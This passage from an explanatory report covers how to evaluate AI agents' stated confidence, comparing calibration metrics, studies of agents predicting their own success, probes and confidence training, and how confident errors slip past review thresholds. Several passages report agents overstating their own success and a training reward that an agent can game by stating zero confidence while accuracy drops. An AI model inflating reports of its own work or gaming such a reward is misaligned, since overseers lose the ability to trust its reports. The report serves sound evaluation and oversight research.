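| Reliability | How much does miscalibration cost? | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | How much do success rates differ between groups? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| ECE | How far is confidence from the success rate, on average? | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | How often does a success get a higher probability than a failure? | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

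### The constant forecast

The constant forecast beats the agent on the Brier score, the log score and ECE, but it doesn't help in choosing which fixes to deploy. Although the agent's probabilities are too high, they separate fixes that work 60% of the time from fixes that work 20% of the time. A forecast with a better Brier score can therefore lead to worse decisions.

ECE is the easiest measure to satisfy in this way. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to the accuracy has a calibration error of zero. A model can also score well by accident. In a small 2026 benchmark that asked six models for the number of species in various groups of birds, GPT-4o ranked as the best calibrated by ECE because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied and were close to each other.

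Recalibration can produce nearly the same result from forecasts that do vary. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review software patches, its probabilities had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Fitting a curve that converts each probability to a better calibrated one, a method known as Platt scaling, reduced the ECE to 0.01. As with temperature scaling on yes/no questions, the AUROC does not change. Someone who saw only the new ECE would think the reviewer excellent, though it could barely tell good patches from bad ones. (An evaluator should also fit such a curve on different tasks from those used for scoring, or the result will look better than it is.)

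*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts that a constant forecast can push ECE towards zero, but still considers AUROC less useful for deployment, because a ranking doesn't show whether the stated probabilities match how often the agent is right. This objection is fair if people will read the agent's 0.9 as a probability. AUROC is more informative than ECE if the evaluator only needs to know which outputs to send for review and can recalibrate the probabilities.

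### How binning changes the result

ECE depends on how many bins are used. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 models whether share prices would be higher ten trading days later. For the 257 forecasts the models chose to make, ECE was 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15. Errors probably cancelled in the five-bin calculation. Prices rose in only 35% of the cases where the models put the chance between 55% and 65%, and in 67% of the cases where they put it between 35% and 45%. With five bins, most of these forecasts fall into the 40% to 60% bin, where the average forecast is close to the share of cases in which prices rose.

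The mean probability over all the forecasts was also close to the base rate, at 49.1% against 50.6%. But the forecasts did badly on the other measures, with a skill score of −0.124 and an AUROC of 0.346. An AUROC that low means that when one price rose and another did not, the models usually gave the higher probability to the one that did not.

Using more bins reduces this cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each, so chance produces larger gaps. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives each task in a group a 0.8 probability of success. The gap between 0.8 and the observed success rate will average about 0.03 with 100 tasks, 0.10 with ten, and 0.32 with one. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors never cancel, and small samples make agents look less calibrated than they are. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee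 a correct estimate of the squared version of calibration error without further assumptions, however much data there is.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) found that plots of rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The paper instead assumes that the true success rate never falls as the forecast rises, and uses the data to form the groups. The method sorts the forecasts from low to high and starts with each distinct value as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower success rate than the one before it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the rates no longer fall. The success rate of each final group is the recalibrated probability for its members. Siegert's subtractions then give a miscalibration term and a discrimination term that add up exactly, without anyone choosing bins.

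This method can hide an inverse relation between stated probabilities and outcomes, because it merges groups whose success rates fall as the stated probability rises. Aggarwal's forecasts were substantially related to the outcomes, but in the wrong direction. The method gives them a miscalibration term of 0.039 and a discrimination term of only 0.008, which wrongly suggests almost no relation. An AUROC well below 0.5 reveals the inverse relation.

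### Models that use only a few numbers

Binning causes more trouble when a model uses only a few confidence values. For each of the six models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Most bins are then nearly empty, and ECE mainly depends on how closely the success rates at one or two common values match those values. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

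Murphy's decomposition is simple when a model repeats a few confidence values, because the evaluator can group by the exact value and needs no bins. But the repetition also limits how the confidence can be used. If two thirds of an agent's actions have a confidence of 100, raising the review threshold from 97 to 99.9 sends none of them to review. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better in all seven models they tested when they asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. The change is easy to make, but they tested it on quiz and mathematics questions, not on agents.

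### Comparing scores across tasks and agents

Brier scores from different task sets are not comparable, because the uncertainty term differs. A constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.25 if half the tasks succeed but 0.09 if one in ten does. A score of 0.15 is therefore better than the constant forecast on the first set but worse on the second. On questions with four options, an agent that guesses and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline.

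The same problem arises when two agents attempt the same tasks but succeed at different rates. In the patch-review experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, and its reviews had a Brier score of 0.40. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, and its reviews scored 0.36. The uncertainty terms are 0.23 and 0.20, so about three quarters of Claude's apparent advantage comes from its lower success rate. The skill scores, −0.76 for GPT and −0.83 for Claude, rank the two in the opposite order. With 100 tasks, neither ranking is reliable, but both models did far worse than a constant forecast of their own success rates would have.

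An agent that nearly always fails can have a respectable Brier score. If it gives a probability of 0.42 to tasks that it never completes, its ECE is 0.42 but its Brier score is only 0.18, better than the 0.25 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets on coin flips. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a similar case, in which Llama 3 got most of a set of Chinese questions wrong. Its ECE of 0.42 in Chinese was its worst in any language, but its Brier score of 0.196 was the second best among the non-English languages.

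ECE and AUROC don't carry over to new tasks either. Calibration depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so an agent that is calibrated on easy repairs may be badly overconfident on hard ones.

How an evaluator handles missing answers can also distort a comparison. A model that refuses to give a probability on the hardest questions will look better if the evaluator leaves those questions out. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random guess among four options, with 25% confidence. An agent's tasks rarely have four options, so an evaluator of agents can instead report the number of refusals and compare agents only on tasks for which all of them gave a probability.

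### Small samples and repeated runs

Ten fixes are too few to establish that the coding agent is miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated agent made the same ten forecasts, its ECE would average 0.15 and would be 0.20 or more about 39% of the time. An evaluator can estimate such figures for any set of forecasts by drawing random outcomes using the agent's probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the real ECE is well within the simulated range, the data are little evidence of miscalibration.

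Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to find the margin of error for any of these scores. They draw N tasks at random with replacement from the original N, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and compute the score. They repeat this at least a thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. The interval can be wide even with 100 long tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58, Kaddour and colleagues found an interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rests on only 22 successful tasks.

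The bootstrap needs to draw whole tasks rather than single rows of the results file. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks, for 1,000 outcomes. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on new tasks. The standard error of its success rate is then 0.07, but treating the rows as independent gives 0.016, which makes the confidence interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be. Real agents are less consistent than this, so the true standard error lies between the two figures. Drawing whole tasks with all their runs gives an estimate that reflects how consistent the agent is.

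The definition of a task depends on what the rows have in common. In Aggarwal's study, a task is one stock on one date, because all 12 models answered questions about the same price movement. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which tests how well models mark students' answers, draws students and keeps each student's answers together. When two agents have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores in every draw. Hard tasks then tend to affect both agents, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than comparing two separate intervals would suggest.

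### What to report

For each agent and set of tasks, an evaluator should report the number of tasks, the success rate, the Brier score with its skill score, the reliability and resolution terms, and AUROC with ties counted as half. The scores should have 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. ECE is optional and means little without its bins and the value a perfectly calibrated agent would get by chance.

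It also helps to list every probability the agent gave, with the number of tasks and successes for each. For the coding agent, the list has two lines: five forecasts of 0.9 with three successes, and five forecasts of 0.3 with one success. Readers can compute every score in this section from this list, but they can't compute the intervals if the agent ran the same task more than once.

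## Asking an agent whether it will succeed at a long task

An agent that repairs a program reads files, forms a theory, edits code and runs commands. To predict success, it has to judge whether the whole sequence will end in a working program. Small errors in an agent's estimate of its own reliability grow over such a sequence. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.95, all of them succeed with probability 0.36. An agent that believes the per-step probability is 0.98 will expect 0.67, so overconfidence of 3 points about each step becomes 31 points about the task.

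Real agents also notice and undo some of their mistakes. If the agent repairs four in five of its faulty steps, its chance of getting through all 20 rises from 0.36 to 0.82. It therefore has to judge both how often it makes errors and how well it catches them. Errors can also come from outside the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points to services that fail and tools that return noisy data, which an agent can't foresee from what the model knows.

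An evaluator can ask an agent for its probability of success before the work, to decide whether to give it the task. Asking during the work could help the evaluator stop a run that is likely to fail, and asking afterwards could help them decide whether to accept the result. In software repair, later estimates have hardly been better than earlier ones, even though the agent had more information by then. In web research, the estimates improved mainly at the very end.

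### Before, during and after a software repair

Kaddour and colleagues compared these moments in February 2026, using three models and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines in four files on average. Automated tests decided whether each repair worked. Fresh copies of the same model made the estimates, rather than the working agent itself, and they could read and search the code but not run it. One copy saw only the task and the original code, and another read the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Two more reviewed the finished patch, one of them with instructions to look for bugs first.

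The table gives the mean probability of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
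| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Tasks actually solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In the ordinary review, the models overestimated their success rates by 34 to 55 points. The standard error of a success rate over 100 tasks is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3.

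The evidence on discrimination is much weaker. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had a patch to look at. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, about dark mode in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. However, the experiment is too small to establish that seeing the patch made the estimates worse, or that Claude did better than guessing at either point. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 afterwards (0.42 to 0.67).

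The reviewers might have been overconfident because they favoured their own model's work. To check this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did solve more tasks. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance that its own patches were correct and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

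The estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's mean dropped from 58% to 17%, well below its true success rate. The decline did little to distinguish failing runs from successful ones, because the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (by 46 points) than in those that failed (by 38). Stopping every run rated below 50% at the last check would have ended most of Claude's successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes. The prompt may have contributed to the decline, because it included questions about signs of confusion and whether the agent had found the root cause.

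### Does looking for bugs add information?

Telling the agents to look for bugs improved their calibration. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task on the Open Library catalogue's software, the patch was a one-line addition that looked right but failed. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

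But when most patches fail, any instruction that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed patches. Both should fall by the same amount if the prompt only makes the reviewer more pessimistic, but estimates for failed patches should fall further if the reviewer finds real bugs.

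| Average fall in the estimate | Working patches | Failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt apparently added no information. Platt scaling the estimates from the ordinary reviews gave far better calibration at no extra cost per task. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, and AUROC rose, but differences of this size could be chance. Even with the prompt, all three models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of their own success rate.

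Consulting several models is not a reliable fix either, because they can share the same bias. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed (counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success) in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The bug-finding reviewers agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. The timing of the question differed as well as the prompt, so the prompt alone may not explain the difference.

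### When the working agent rates itself

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests whether models can predict their own success. The first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers told Llama, GPT and Claude models that a failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked how likely they were to solve each problem in one attempt. The models attempted the problems separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before predicting whether it would succeed.

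Every model predicted that it would solve more problems than it did, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models were less overconfident in the Claude family, but not in the GPT or Llama families. In a further experiment, models could decline paid problems, and their choices mostly followed their own inflated estimates of success.

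To study long tasks, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models or settings, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each call it estimated the probability that it would fix the fault, and it gave another estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told it in the prompt that they were judging its estimates, not its repairs.

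All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first step only for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, but confidence in the failing runs gradually caught up. Models that reason before acting did no better than the others.

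Claude's confidence therefore rose during the work in this experiment but fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The model versions, tasks and prompts all differed, so it is hard to say why. Point of view may also matter, because an agent that has just taken what it considers a sensible step will probably report progress, whereas a fresh copy reading an unfinished record may notice what is still missing. Testing this would require asking both about the same runs.

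### Newer models, and why early estimates fail

Overconfidence persists in some newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict, from the task description alone, their success on terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and by 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

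*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked some of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to predict how long tasks would take them. The models mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate. This doesn't measure confidence in success, but it suggests that models' errors about themselves are not always optimistic.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed study of how estimates change during a run. It tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on difficult questions that they answered by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The AUROC of that confidence was about 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the last step. The agents remained overconfident, as their mean confidence was 77% at the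 halfway point and 65% at the end, while about 31% of the runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. In one run, an agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% when it found the page on Francis Bartels. The earlier figures were mostly about searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the source of this question, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last change (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. However, someone watching a run can't know which change will be the last.

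An agent that edits files can't change direction as freely, because its earlier edits remain. On terminal tasks, three of the models changed direction less often, and their confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Low confidence halfway through is therefore a better reason to step in when an agent is changing a system than when it is only looking things up. For web research, Li and colleagues got better results with the same number of steps by letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low.

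### Search results and error messages

The agent's tools also affect how easily it can discover that it is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with running code. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered questions without tools, with a tool, and with a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to use one. The researchers then averaged the model's stated confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

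| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

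Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent mistakes finding a text for finding the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the difference. The untrained model was also bad at using code, and repeated failures could have lowered its confidence. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when it had to use code. Even the lowest confidence in the table, 0.86, is very high for answers that are all wrong.

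If the explanation is right, it may help explain why AUROCs differed between two studies. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who could not run the code, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Li and colleagues' terminal agents, who saw the output of their own commands, reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The studies also used different models and tasks.

### Predicting success from the record of the run

An evaluator can train a separate predictor on finished runs instead of asking the agent. Zhang and colleagues published a method of this kind, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, in January 2026. It summarizes the token probabilities of everything the agent wrote in 48 numbers. These cover how certainty changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the run's size, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression turns the numbers into a probability of success.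 One version of the method keeps all 48, and the other drops those that contribute little.

This simple model suits the problem because labelled runs are expensive. Trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more consistent errors than neural networks that read the raw sequence. The most informative number usually came from the first or last step.

On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the smaller version lowered the ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell further, from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC only rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of that drop in ECE must have come from lowering the estimates to match a low success rate, since the method was hardly better than stated confidence at telling successful runs from failed ones.

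Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a predictor trained on one set of tasks works on another. The table compares this predictor with one trained on the target tasks, using the smaller version in each case.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
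| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven question sets together | GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The predictor trained on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its ECE was very poor because its probabilities were far from the success rate on the new tasks. A modest number of labelled runs might be enough to recalibrate it. The transfer from simple facts to GPQA is a more serious failure, because the ranking got worse too. The method also works only where token probabilities are available.

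With an open model, the evaluator can also read the activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tests probes on agent tasks rather than quiz questions and introduces two methods. The Action Representation Probe takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 numbers that describe how far and how steadily the activations move from one point of the run to the next.

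They tested both on three small coding models (Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and 7B, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B) and three kinds of task (shell commands, database queries and Python functions). The action probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The probe had a higher AUROC than Zhang and colleagues' method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and a higher AUROC than average token probability in all nine. Its Brier skill scores, measured against a constant forecast of the success rate, ranged from 0.04 to 0.31, so it always improved on that forecast, but sometimes very little.

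Ranking the methods by ECE would have put a different one first. For DeepSeek-Coder on shell commands, the recalibrated average token probability had an ECE of 0.006, the second lowest in the comparison, but an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

Mammen and colleagues suggest that such a probe could stop an agent just before a bad action, using almost no computation. But their main test gave the probe the whole run, so it doesn't show how well the probe works partway through. The runs had at most ten turns, and each probe was tested on the same kind of task it was trained on.

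### Training the agent on how its runs end

A developer can also train the agent to state better probabilities. The obvious reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence q. This reward has a flaw when the training also affects how well the agent works, because an agent that always states q = 0 gets zero reward whether its answer is correct (1 − 1) or wrong (0 − 0). When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%.

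The alternative reward gives a correct answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) points and a wrong one −β₂q², where q is the stated probability of being correct and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A correct answer therefore earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0. If the two constants are equal, stating the true probability still maximizes the expected reward. With this reward, accuracy held up at 45.5%, the ECE was 0.30, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. On factual questions outside the training data, the ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

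These rewards depend on whether a final answer is right. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara instead trains an agent to state a confidence at every step that predicts how the run will end. The paper reports results for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent attempted each training task six times. Every step in an attempt was labeled with that attempt's outcome, 1 or 0, and earned one minus the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the label. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task.

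Hathidara tested four variants of this reward. All four variants lowered the ECE over all steps, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing task success, which stayed near 20%. Much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning the base rate. Failed runs have more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The first three steps of each run give better evidence of improvement. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of them with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

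AUROC over all steps can be misleading here because failed runs last longer. A rule that gives later steps lower scores, without using the agent's confidence, matched or outperformed the trained agents. Over the first three steps, the same rule was no better than guessing, so the gains there must come from something else.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. An agent may know which tasks it tends to fail, or it may know which of its attempts at the same task is going badly. The ability to recognise hard tasks helps in deciding what to hand to a person. Only the ability to compare attempts helps in choosing among several tries or deciding to restart one. In ALFWorld, the gain was in recognising tasks. When the comparison covered only attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement.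 (Kaddour and colleagues had one run per task for each model, so their AUROCs can't separate the two abilities either.)

Training gave more encouraging results in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where the AUROC within the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, although the gain disappeared over the full run. A 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld also improved slightly overall, from 0.70 to 0.73. Live tests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so these results don't show whether an agent that learns to predict its failures in one environment can also predict them in another.

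## Finding confident errors

A common safeguard lets an agent act alone when its confidence is high and sends everything else to a person. Confident errors get past this safeguard. An agent can make many of them even if its average calibration looks acceptable, so an evaluator has to look for them separately.

### Two rates

Suppose the coding agent makes 600 fixes. It gives 200 of them a probability of at least 0.9, and 30 of those fail. Another 120 fail among the remaining 400, which makes 150 failures in all. The 30 confident errors give two rates:

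- The failure rate of confident actions is 30/200 = 15%.
- The confident share of failures is 30/150 = 20%.

A deployer who lets the agent act automatically at 0.9 or above needs the failure rate of confident actions, which shows how many of the fixes that go out without review will fail (15% here). An auditor who wants to know how many failures the safeguard misses needs the confident share of failures. That share is 20% here, so a person reviewing every fix below 0.9 would have seen the other 80% of the failures.

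The failure rate of confident fixes can differ greatly from the confident share of failures. If the agent had given a confidence of 0.9 or more to only two fixes and one had failed, the first rate would be 50% and the second below 1%. The failure rate of confident fixes should also be compared with the overall failure rate, which is 25% here, so confident fixes are safer than average. If the agent had made 1,000 fixes with the same 150 failures, confident fixes would fail exactly as often as the others, and high confidence would not indicate a safer fix.

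Two studies from 2026 report enough data to work out both rates. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models, which had only learned to predict text, and to versions of those models further trained to follow instructions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students sampled models 50 times on each of a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In the table, these answers count as confident if at least 80% of the samples agreed.

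| Model | Confident answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were confident |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 28% | about 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | about 70% |

When GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong almost half the time. Checking only the answers where samples disagreed would have missed most of the errors, since the samples agreed on 77% of all answers. In a smaller test of 48 questions with ten samples each, Ding found that 20% of the high-agreement answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were wrong, and 36% of those from the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would inflate all of these error rates.

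Huang and colleagues report that confident errors in Mistral-7B rose 14-fold after tuning, from 0.4% to 6.1% of all questions. Part of the increase came from the tuned model giving more than twice as many confident answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose about sixfold. The chat format explains some of the increase, but three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when given the same bare prompts.

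Models can make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge, not just when they lack it. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of models' errors on questions they demonstrably could answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

### Risk–coverage curves

Both rates depend on the cut-off. A risk–coverage curve shows the failure rate at every possible cut-off. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the actions from highest to lowest confidence and accepts them in that order. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of actions accepted so far and selective risk as the failure rate among them. The coding agent's selective risk is 15% at 33% coverage and 25% at 100% coverage. If its confidence were uninformative, the risk would be about 25% at every coverage.

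The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It depends on the overall failure rate as well as on the confidence signal, so it is best for comparing signals on the same set of actions. It also gives weight to levels of coverage that no deployer would choose.

A deployer can use the curve to find the error rate at a given coverage, or the coverage at a given error rate. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models checked their own answers to school science questions. For Qwen-7B, using the result of this check as the confidence signal, instead of average token probability, reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%. It also increased the share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 10%, from 1% to 46%.

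The best place on the curve depends on the gains and losses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the average value per question, for a decision threshold τ, as

U = coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

A success scores 1 − τ here and a failure scores −τ, so at τ = 0.8 one failure cancels four successes. Accepting only the coding agent's 200 confident fixes then gives U = 0.33 × 0.05 = +0.017, while accepting all 600 gives −0.05. Each risk on the curve is an average over everything accepted so far, so the point where accepting more becomes harmful can be hard to see. The deployer should therefore check the failure rate of the next group of actions. Here the remaining 400 fixes fail 30% of the time, above the 20% that this threshold allows.

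### How many confident cases are needed

The left end of the curve, where confidence is highest, rests on the fewest cases. Suppose an agent takes n confident actions and none fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An agent that takes 100 confident actions without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3% on such actions. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 299 confident actions without a failure, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one action fails, getting the bound below 1% takes 473 confident actions instead of 299. If only a third of the agent's actions are confident, the evaluator needs about 900 actions to get 299 confident ones.

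This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the evaluator fixed the cut-off before seeing the results. As with the bootstrap, repeated runs of one task do not count as separate cases. If the evaluator chooses a cut-off because it has no failures above it, then computes the bound from the same results, the bound will be too low.

### Why agreement misses repeated errors

Running an agent several times may catch some errors without checking the outcomes, because a model that is guessing should give different answers. This method misses errors that the agent repeats in every run. Ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy, just as ten identical correct ones do. Taking more samples cannot separate the two cases, because entropy and agreement depend only on how the answers are distributed.

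Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took 15 samples per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and separated errors the model repeated every time from errors that varied. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling correct answers from each kind of error, as a range over models and two sets of factual questions.

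| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors in all 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.79–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly almost by definition, because no correct answer can have lower entropy than an error the model always repeats. The more informative results are that the other signals also get worse, and that repeated errors don't become rarer in larger models. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

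Models often repeat their confident errors. When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of their instruction-tuned models ten times, 68% gave the same false answer again. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51 on the tuned ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where models have often learned the popular wrong answer.

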